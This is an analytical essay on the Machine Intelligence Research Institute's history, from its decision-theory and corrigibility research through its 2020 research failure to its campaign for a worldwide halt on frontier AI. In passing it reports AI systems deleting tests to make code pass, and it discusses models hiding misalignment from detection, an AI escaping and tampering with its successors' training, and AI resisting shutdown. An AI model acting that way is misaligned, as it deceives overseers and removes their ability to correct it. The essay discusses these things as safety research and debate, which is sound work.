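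In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Two copies of an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against each other would then cooperate. The theory drew on earlier work by Yudkowsky and Wei Dai and stated the idea as one general rule. But to apply the rule, an agent must work out what would happen if its procedure gave an output that it does not actually give. Soares and Fallenstein had listed this as an unsolved problem in 2014, and the new theory did not solve it.

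Löb's theorem helps with a related case, in which two programs can read each other's code and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let P be "both cooperate". If P has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so they can prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, so both programs cooperate. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and others published this result in 2014, after work at the institute's workshops. They designed programs that cooperate in this way without letting a defector exploit them.

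*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019; first published online in 2018) brought many of these problems together. Traditional theory puts the agent outside its environment, like somebody playing a video game. A real agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, so it must use a model smaller than the world and reason about itself as another physical thing that can change or break. The survey added a common explanation of why the problems arise but offered few solutions.

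### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of this work. The institute picked five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy, giving some preference to work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four were about probabilities for mathematical claims, and the other was about a system reasoning about itself. Four technical advisers each reviewed two of the four written papers. They were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, and its programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

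The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy thought the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. The institute had spent $1.65 million in 2015, some of it on other work. The advisers mostly did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial, and they agreed the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy was also worried that the institute had little experience of machine learning, and that its undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

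The institute had predicted that, without more time to discuss the work, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. That makes the poor reviews weaker evidence against the research, but it also left donors with no independent way to tell whether the research was going well.

The fifth result, logical induction, had the least outside scrutiny. It was still unpublished, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing it presented in person.

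Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have met most of the institute's needs, but gave $500,000. It was unsure of its judgement, partly because Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted to recognise the institute's early work describing the alignment problem, and it valued having some researchers who expected standard methods to fail.

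In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher had since sent it a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy was also funding more AI safety work elsewhere, so a large grant to the institute would no longer look like a special endorsement. It remained sceptical of the institute's research overall, but now saw a better case that the work might prove extremely valuable. In 2020 it recommended another $7.7 million over two years.

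### The objection from machine learning

None of the three main results dealt with a system that engineers train rather than design. Amodei and Steinhardt had pressed this objection at the October 2013 meeting. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system that learned statistically, much like a neural network, into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he basically would, provided that people understood the learning algorithm fairly well and the system made no decisions about what to do. He would be much more nervous about a black box of evolving programs. He also thought false beliefs were easier to catch than wrong goals, because false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which the system's healthy parts can detect. Nothing in the world corrects a wrong goal, so he wanted rigour in the parts that set goals or rewrite the system.

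Steinhardt doubted that a capable mind would have such parts, since the brain has no small core that makes its decisions. He preferred statistical evidence of good behaviour to proofs. Yudkowsky answered that 10,000 successes in simulation are weak evidence of how the first trial in the real world will go, and even weaker evidence of how a system will behave once it becomes superintelligent. Steinhardt objected that the world changes constantly, so a system that could not cope with change would never become superintelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that this would eliminate systems with false beliefs, but not systems with bad goals.

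Yudkowsky's warning applies to neural networks as much as to hand-written programs, because companies train the networks on one set of situations and then use them in others. His remedy is harder to apply to them, because it needs a goal that engineers can find in the design and prove things about, and today's networks consist of billions of numbers that no one chose individually.

The institute replied, in part, that it had never expected its research to make such systems safe. Muehlhauser said at the meeting that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning". Yudkowsky doubted that giving such a project a list of results would make its AI safe. The research was for a team that would design its AI for safety from the start. The institute also maintained that some problems would arise with almost any advanced AI, and that researchers could identify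 them early through theory. In its 2016 agenda, the institute went further to address the objection and looked for ways to align systems descended from the machine learning of the time.

The first part of this reply is consistent, but it makes the value of the research depend on a careful team building AI by another method before anyone else succeeds with machine learning, and no such team is apparent. Deep learning now produces all the leading systems, and those systems do a growing share of AI research, so this is largely the situation in which the reviewers expected the agenda to help least.

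Yudkowsky also underestimated how much others would do. Steinhardt predicted that companies would want ways to give AI goals that nobody could write down by hand, though he knew of no one working on the general problem. Yudkowsky expected that no one would be working on it in 30 years either. Four years later, in 2017, Christiano, Amodei and others published a method for teaching a program its goal from people's comparisons of its behaviour, and AI companies have since built on it. The method does not guarantee that the program learns the right goal, but it was progress on the problem, made with machine learning.

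### What researchers still use

Corrigibility has spread furthest. Researchers now use the word for whether a language model accepts correction or shutdown, which they can test without giving the model a utility function. Some researchers also still work on the original mathematical problem. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal, so that an AI that escaped human control would switch itself off. The 2015 paper had warned that such an agent might do harm to make people press the shutdown button. Goldstein thinks this danger is less serious than it looks, because an AI with access to its own off-button would press it.

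Work on self-trust continues on a smaller scale, though by 2020 the institute's leaders were beginning to think that such theory would arrive too late. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself, and presents two that do not. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport drop the demand for proof in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They use versions of Dai's decision theory to sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would keep its properties as it changes. They credit Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

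Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, takes up the institute's old question of whether anyone can verify that a safety property will survive self-modification. For a system that stays fixed, he proves that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AI without error, in every case and in a practical amount of time. This limit rules out a verification method that works on any AI. Engineers might still be able to prove something about one AI designed to allow such a proof, which is what the institute had hoped to do.

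## Why did it lose faith in its own research?

Designing an AI that people can prove things about takes time, and in early 2017 the institute's senior staff decided that they probably had less time than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives several reasons. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had all made general AI their stated goal, and the field was attracting more money and attention. AlphaGo had also gone in a few months from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best, without any conceptual breakthrough. This suggested that AI might match other human abilities without many new ideas.

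The institute's researchers thought it somewhat more likely that general AI would be built sooner than they had a year or two before. They disagreed with one another, but as a group they still saw a medium-to-high chance that nobody would have built it by 2035.

In the same post, Soares scored each year's progress on the older research from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and compared the scores with his predictions.

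| Area | 2015: predicted, actual | 2016: predicted, actual | 2017: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for mathematical claims, and learning about a world that contains the agent | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about more intelligent successors | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Tolerating the makers' errors | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what the AI should value | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |

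Progress matched or beat the predictions in the three more abstract areas. It was worst on tolerating errors, which includes corrigibility, and on specifying values. Those two areas deal most directly with whether an AI has the right goals and whether people can correct it if it doesn't. Soares was grading his own organisation, but he had little reason to score these two areas too low.

### A smaller job for the first powerful AI

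By then the institute had also lowered its ambitions for the first powerful AI. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, required the makers to get the AI's whole goal right. In its appeal to donors at the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) wanted them to attempt much less. It started from a good long-run future and worked backwards, asking at each step what would most likely have come just before:

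1. Humanity works out what kind of future it wants, without having to hurry.
2. To do so, it needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and better judgement.
3. Before that, somebody has to end the acute risk period, the time during which some group could build a superintelligence that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it.
4. Ending it takes a new technology, and the likeliest way to get one soon enough is to have an AI do a small set of science and engineering tasks.
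5. That AI should have the bare minimum of ability for those tasks, because every extra ability makes alignment harder.
6. A careful project has to build it, with enough of a lead to spend time on safety and a good understanding of how each part of the system works.
7. AI researchers therefore have to steer early towards designs that people can understand.

The institute aimed its own research at the last step. It did not think any existing project was careful enough for the sixth step, but it hoped to pass on what it learned to the leading developers. This was very different from its earlier plan to build the first superintelligence itself.

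Yudkowsky's usual example of a big enough task is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that companies use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful an AI would need to be to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

So the job was still large, though smaller than running the world well. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) objected that a company with enough power to enforce such a policy could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political influence was more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky believed.

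The plan also needed every step to work. Suppose each of four steps has a 50% chance: researchers find an understandable design, developers adopt it, a careful project gets far enough ahead, and its AI then does the job safely. The whole plan then has about a 6% chance of working. MIRI described it only as the most plausible way for things to go well, and never said that a good outcome was likely.

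### New foundations, in private

To find an understandable design, the institute added a second line of research that relied more on engineering. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), which Soares signed, describes it in general terms. Engineers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly measures the error in the network's output and slightly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce it. The resulting network is opaque, and Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a different foundation, about as widely useful but transparent from the start.

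MIRI's researchers did not expect this research to compete with ordinary machine learning soon, or even to tell pictures of cats from other pictures. Soares called its purpose deconfusion, which meant making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, he had been baffled that infinity plus eight is still infinity. By twenty, he had learned the concepts mathematicians had invented to make sense of this, and he wanted similar concepts for alignment.

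The older research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but good programmers could help with the new work. The institute planned to hire about ten researchers within two years, most of them software engineers. Soares wrote in 2018 that no one involved expected the work "to die soon", and that some hoped it would lead to solutions to all the basic problems of aligning an AI for limited tasks.

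The institute also stopped publishing most of its results. It had kept its exploratory work private since 2017, and from 2018 it kept nearly everything private unless someone specifically decided to release it. One reason was the fear of helping careless AI builders. Soares thought the institute should tell everyone if alignment research produced something like interval arithmetic, which tracks errors by replacing each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, but does not make computers any faster. However, the research might instead produce something like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat by itself but was central to the invention of machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery an idea would lead to.

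Soares also believed that secrecy helped people think. Researchers who worried about the consequences of an idea tended to avoid having it, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he doubted that many of them wanted the institute's half-formed thoughts.

He expected this to make it harder for the institute to recruit and judge researchers. Donors would see less of what they were funding, and scientists elsewhere could offer fewer corrections. He wrote that most of these costs would "probably be paid in full".

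The worst problem was probably the loss of outside correction. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers could at least read the papers and say they were unimpressed. With the new work, the institute had to rely mostly on its own staff to judge whether the research was making progress.

Secrecy also fitted badly with the belief that time was short. Soares admitted that if deep learning was already close to general AI, the institute's discoveries were unlikely to speed it up. The fear of a leak therefore made most sense if there was plenty of time, which is when quick progress was least urgent. He answered that he did not want a policy that was safe only if time was short. That is reasonable, but secrecy would deprive the institute of outside criticism however much time there was.

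### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 the institute reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because slow progress was not much use if general AI might arrive first.

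Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others started different experiments. Money was not the problem, since the institute's spending peaked in 2020 at about four times its 2017 budget.

The institute's older mathematical research continued. Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on how an agent should reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities it considers. But the institute's leaders saw no replacement for the failed research, which had been their best hope. They remained "quite pessimistic" about most other proposals for alignment too, so they did not adopt anyone else's approach.

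In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee calls a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" and says that it produced essentially nothing. Both could be true, but outsiders cannot judge whether the bet was a good one because the institute did not share the technical details of its private research.

### How serious was "Death with Dignity"?

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that the institute had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that the institute had not solved it. He thought Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in time. Christopher Olah was trying to find out what happens inside neural networks, but Yudkowsky expected this work to produce, at most, a speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. He thought the company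 building the system would carry on anyway, because the warning was uncertain and its rivals were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook's laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

Yudkowsky suggested that people measure their work by how much it raised the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and doubling the odds counts as one "bit" of dignity. Going from a 0.1% chance to 0.2% adds about one bit, and so does going from 33% to 50%. Somebody choosing between two projects with known effects would make the same choice using the chance of survival itself, because whatever raises the odds more also raises the chance more. But measuring in bits changes how the work feels when success looks very unlikely.

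Despite the title, Yudkowsky wanted people to keep trying. He warned them against lying to keep up morale, and against assuming that a favourite scheme would work just because everyone was doomed otherwise. He wanted them to be well placed to use any unexpected luck. Ladish objected to the attitude in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Even if Yudkowsky was right about the odds, Ladish found talk of dying with dignity depressing and thought it would make him less effective.

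The date left readers unsure how much of this to believe. The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then says the way to decide is to work out what is true. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and this answer were jokes. Yudkowsky really was that pessimistic, but the institute had not adopted dignity as a strategy or given up on reducing the danger.

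The institute's researchers also differed in how pessimistic they were. In a survey about a year earlier, five of them put the chance of AI going disastrously wrong at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Soares had been gloomy for much longer. In 2014, before he ran the institute, he reportedly gave humanity a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, then lost that hope.

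### What "AGI Ruin" said about the field

In June 2022 Yudkowsky gave his reasons in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of more than forty points. In a later revision on the institute's website, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he says he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that really work. He would settle for a powerful, useful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

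But he thinks people have to find those methods before a deadline and use them correctly on the first attempt that matters. He also concludes that the limited system of 2017 would still be too dangerous, because an AI able to stop other companies from building a stronger one would also be able to kill everyone. It would not be safe by default, so its makers would need to make it corrigible, and the institute "tried and failed" to find a formula for that.

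He is as harsh about other researchers. He writes that almost all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, that the field cannot tell which work is real progress, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. The institute's own record gives some support to his claim that progress is hard to recognize. In 2018 its leaders thought their private research was promising, but two years later they thought it had largely failed.

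### Christiano's reply, and how it looks now

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that AI had a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, that many safety projects avoided the hard problems, and that no existing plan was especially likely to work without a lot of revision. But he thought Yudkowsky was far too sure that research would fail.

He accepted that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he thought they could still learn something useful beforehand by making small versions of the failures they feared and testing remedies on those. This has held up fairly well. When programmers asked earlier AI systems to make a program pass its tests, the systems would sometimes delete the tests. As a commenter on lc's *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) points out, newer systems do this less often. Another commenter finds Anthropic's reports less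 reassuring, because the company's methods for detecting misalignment depend heavily on its models being unable to hide it, and that is becoming a less safe assumption as the models improve.

The two men also disagreed about whether AI could help with the research before it became dangerous. Christiano expected that by the time AI could double the speed of AI research, it would also greatly speed up work on alignment. Yudkowsky thought people would not be able to safely check the AI's best ideas. Christiano answered that in almost every field, checking research is much easier than producing it.

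AI systems have now been speeding up AI research for some time without causing a catastrophe, so Christiano was right that useful help would come first. How much they help with alignment is less clear. lc notes that companies already train models to study the insides of other models and to catch them cheating on tasks. One commenter says automated safety research has produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research, and suggests this is because safety experiments often need less computing power, so an AI can try more of them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replies that current models are poor at conceptual research, and that nobody knows how to make them much better at it without making them better at everything else, including building more powerful AI.

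Since that exchange in the spring of 2026, AI has become much better at research, especially in mathematics. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a method would keep a superintelligence aligned. So Christiano's point about checking holds for much of the work but may not hold for the part that worries Yudkowsky most.

Christiano expected AI to gradually get better at improving itself, and he criticised Yudkowsky for expecting sudden jumps. lc thinks that no such jump has happened yet, and that engineers therefore only have to keep each model aligned as they move to the next. One reader answers that the danger could still arrive suddenly, because a model only slightly better than the one before might be just capable enough to escape and tamper with its successors' training. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with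 Yudkowsky* says AI might improve gradually until it can do research on its own, then reach superintelligence so quickly that nobody gets to use it as a safe assistant.

Christiano has made mistakes too. He lost a bet with Yudkowsky about how soon AI would do well enough at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the discussion of lc's post, Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to the gradual course he had predicted, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

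He also accused Yudkowsky of dismissing research into the workings of neural networks without knowing the field well. A small test may soon come from a public forecasting market, where people bet on whether researchers will, by the end of 2026, have found a useful pattern inside a language model that would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky bet until the market's estimate fell to 25%. Even a "no" would be ambiguous, since it could mean the patterns inside these models are simple and familiar.

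Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody has a plan is still somewhat persuasive. Christiano doubted that successful efforts usually have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wanted, but one commenter describes Anthropic's plan as trying every available method and hoping that this is enough by the time a model can take over the research.

### Was it the problem, the institute or the time?

A shortage of time best explains why the institute stopped when it did. It needed to finish its new foundations before companies built powerful AI by gradient descent, but the companies were faster. This does not explain why the research was slow. The institute was also acting on a predicted deadline. Six years later nobody has built a superintelligence, so the project could have continued for at least that long, although it is hard to see who would have adopted the results.

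Christiano blamed the institute more than the difficulty of the problem. He wrote that it would probably be unable to make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. A good deal of evidence suggests that it was badly placed to do this work. It had only about twenty researchers even after its expansion, its staff had little experience of machine learning when Open Philanthropy reviewed it, and it then cut itself off from most outside criticism. A stronger and more open group would probably have made more progress, but it probably would not have solved alignment, since much larger and richer companies have not solved it either.

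The failed project is weak evidence that alignment itself is hard. The institute was trying to replace the most successful method in AI and make the replacement transparent, and it could have failed at that even if there were a manageable way to align neural networks. Its failure on corrigibility is slightly stronger evidence, because other researchers have not found a full solution either. Christiano thought people had put so little total effort into alignment that nobody yet knew how hard it was.

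Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that alignment was too hard for people as they are now. A reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) quotes a footnote giving their view that humanity should not attempt alignment at its "current level of cognitive ability". They would rather people enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter humans.

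## Why did it begin to call for a halt?

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted smarter humans to solve alignment, which only makes sense if something stops the AI companies in the meantime. Yet the institute did not draw this conclusion when its main research project failed. Soares's December 2020 post about the failure did not mention government policy. For the next two years the institute looked for a better technical plan, kept some small research projects going and argued with other researchers about how bad the situation was. It first publicly asked for a halt in March 2023.

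### A ban seemed out of reach

The institute's leaders did not believe that governments would ever agree to stop. In a September 2021 discussion quoted by one of his readers, Yudkowsky said he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and built powerful computers only at one hidden base. He added that Earth "was never going to go down that route". The following April, some readers of "Death with Dignity" suggested policy as a solution. He told them to first win a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily, in order to study them. He thought campaigners would learn a great deal if they won and would lose their optimism sooner if they failed.

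Soares made the argument at more length in October 2022, in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. A warning shot is a smaller disaster that alerts people to a bigger one. His example was Covid, which killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments kept funding risky virus experiments afterwards, even though Soares reckoned that the main push for them came from half a dozen researchers who found them interesting. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it and its danger is harder to explain, so he saw no reason to expect governments to handle it better.

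The institute was also wary of attention. It had kept most of its research private since 2018 to avoid helping careless AI developers. A public campaign carries a similar risk, because an official who hears that a superintelligence could defeat any army may want his own country to build one first.

### Was that a reasonable judgement?

Soares's readers offered the counterexamples that governments have kept nuclear weapons from spreading to most countries, destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons and banned CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. But one reader recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons are not much use against a modern army, and manufacturers had good substitutes for CFCs. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent, because many governments did want them. The United States and the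 Soviet Union both gained from limiting their spread and could put pressure on smaller countries. But the two kept their own weapons, while a halt to AI would require the leading countries to stop their own work.

In December 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that the institute sponsored, called not building the dangerous machine an obvious option that deserved at least some consideration (*Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace 2022). People who worked on alignment met "mountainous challenges" with enthusiasm, she wrote, but dismissed slowing AI down as too hard. She did not think slowing AI down was clearly harder than designing a safe machine able to take over the world before anyone else built a dangerous one.

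Yudkowsky's test case has since had a mixed result. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson writes in *Caring, the problem within* that restrictions on dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States took 13 years to get and came unexpectedly, in an executive order from President Trump. Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed when he wrote. Soares was therefore too pessimistic about the United States, but so far he has been right about the world as a whole.

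The institute was probably right that a worldwide halt was unlikely, but it had less reason not to try for one. It spent years on its 2017 technical plan, which also needed several unlikely things to go well. It could have found out with little effort how officials and ordinary people would react to its arguments, but it had mostly talked to technical people and assumed everyone else would be as indifferent as they were. Still, an earlier campaign might well have failed, because the institute could not point to a product like ChatGPT until late 2022.

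### Early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Both impressed some of the institute's staff more than expected, and made it seem more likely that someone could build a world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas. In a poll that autumn, most of the institute's researchers expected general AI within ten years. The median answer was nine years, though one person said 52.

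The public reaction surprised them more. Yudkowsky gave a bleak interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023, and people took it seriously. Friends told him that outsiders first hearing about the danger tended to say that perhaps nobody should build superintelligence. He wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he had spent twenty years trying to get such a sensible reaction from the industry.

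Other people were also speaking up. In March, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures. In May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed deep learning, also gave warnings. The institute might once have done harm by drawing attention to AI, but governments and investors were now paying attention anyway.

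Malo Bourgon, the institute's new chief executive, attributed the change to less hope of a technical solution in time and more hope of an international agreement. Yudkowsky has emphasised the first reason. When a reader compared his gain-of-function remark with his later policy work, he replied that he had been arguing against people who thought policy would make everything fine. He said he was still not very optimistic about policy, but "there is just nothing else left."

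### "Shut it all down"

Yudkowsky refused to sign the March letter, which called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, because he thought it asked for too little. *TIME* published his alternative on 29 March 2023. He pointed out that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach the abilities it had then, and thought that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take half as long. He knew of no plan that would save the world given six more months.

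Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If the choice were entirely his, he might exempt AI trained only on biology, but he would drop that exemption at once if it complicated matters.

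The passage on enforcement drew the most criticism. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described this as a request to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war Yudkowsky's policy was likely to cause. He replied on 31 March that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons against anyone. He meant that the allies should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He thought they should announce this well in advance, because both world wars had begun with countries unsure what the others would fight over.

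The article supports him on who would use nuclear weapons first. But he had also written that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". Vice's headline is a fair account of that ranking, and it misleads only readers who think it means he wanted a war. The ranking follows from his expectation that a misaligned superintelligence would leave no survivors, since a nuclear war would probably leave some.

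Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He answered that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had learned from George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein to say so openly. He later distinguished individual violence from the force behind a law, which people can predict and avoid, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* challenged this defence, saying they knew of no treaty that allows force against a country that has neither signed it nor attacked a signatory. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor, but no treaty authorised that attack and it broke international law. He had already conceded that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and had called his proposal "extraordinary". He therefore cannot rely on the difference between lawful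 and unlawful force when the target is a country that has not signed, which is the case that caused the argument.

A reader made a more practical complaint. If everyone's life depended on the article, the reader thought, Yudkowsky should have expected people to misread a passage about nuclear war and written it differently. The reader illustrated this with a scene from a book by Sten Nadolny, in which a passenger knows that the pilot is about to make a fatal mistake and has to convince a stewardess as fast as possible. He realises he must speak slowly enough that she does not take him for a hysteric.

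Harlan Stewart, who edits the institute's newsletter, reports that the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the proposal.

### What officials heard

That December, Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a Senate forum on doomsday scenarios, an event the institute would not have predicted a year earlier. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking each of them for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

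Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) gave the senators the same message as the *TIME* article in a calmer tone. He told them his wife's digital graphics business might soon collapse because of AI image generators. He said present systems did not threaten humanity's existence but systems in the near future might. He wrote that people with anything like current understanding would lose control of a smarter-than-human AI.

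His more modest requests were for Congress to set up a register of advanced chips, fund better enforcement of export controls, and require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. He noted that a recent executive order required companies to report test results but did not clearly require them to run tests, which gave them a reason not to test. He did not mention airstrikes, but his much larger requests were for an office with the power to license the most advanced AI and an American-led coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

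The institute has kept up this sort of work. In 2024 its new governance researchers sent comments to the federal standards agency NIST and to four senators who had proposed a framework for AI risks. They also responded to requests from the United Nations and the White House budget office. In late 2025 Bourgon testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

### Policy first, research last

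Bourgon announced the new strategy in January 2024, though he said the institute had adopted it during 2023. Its main aim was to make major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communications came second, mostly to support that aim, and research would probably matter less than either. If governments were not ready for a halt, the institute wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. Bourgon thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse to him.

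Bourgon had taken over from Soares on a trial basis in February 2023 and formally in June. When MIRI announced the change in October, Soares wrote that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths. He added that wider awareness of AI was now opening political possibilities, and that Bourgon was better placed to use them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them a separate research budget.

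At the end of 2022 the institute had only 11 people on its payroll, according to a forum user called Roko. In early 2024 it started a Technical Governance Team with two researchers, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, to work on how governments could regulate and halt AI. The communications team had two people at the start of that year and added three by the end of April.

Meanwhile, most of the remaining alignment researchers left. At the end of June 2024 the institute parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, because Yudkowsky and Soares no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both. In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month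 and that the decision had taken up much of his research time that year.

A reader of the announcement asked why the institute would not sponsor research that people would need during a halt, since the point of a halt is to use the time. Rob Bensinger, who had handled the institute's communications largely alone since 2014, replied that it still funded some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in this kind of research. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the move, but after talking to the team, he decided the team would do better on its own than inside an organisation with no hope in its work.

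### The case for bluntness

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published a plan for the institute to pursue its objective, which was "to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially in national security, and the general public. Duleba also wanted to keep arguing with technical people, because she thought only they could hold the institute to a high standard. In a footnote she wrote that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy.

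Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay close to what politicians already found acceptable, and save the institute's credibility for when it mattered. She refused for three reasons. Many organisations already worked that way, and many of their staff privately agreed with the institute but said something weaker in public. Audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. And a politician who had heard only a mild version of the danger would never support a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. She expected the usual compromises to make most laws meant to keep humanity alive ineffective.

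Under the plan, the communications team would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, since other groups were better at both. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time was already a bottleneck and Duleba wanted another spokesperson if she could find the right one.

The *TIME* article did not obviously discredit more moderate demands, though people usually object to such bluntness on those grounds. Two months after it appeared, the heads of the leading AI companies signed their statement about extinction, and within the year the Senate invited Bourgon to speak. An extreme demand can also make a smaller one, such as a register of chips, look reasonable. But nobody knows how many officials stopped listening after they read about airstrikes.

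A more specific criticism is that MIRI sounds too certain. In December 2024 Mitchell Howe, a former teacher on the communications team, described in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* how hard it was to be readable and strictly accurate at the same time. He worried that if he wrote engagingly, readers would think he was selling them something. A commenter replied that overstatement was the bigger problem. The commenter argued that it would be more reasonable and more persuasive to say that alignment might be very difficult, and that builders should therefore prove their systems safe first, than to say that everyone will die.

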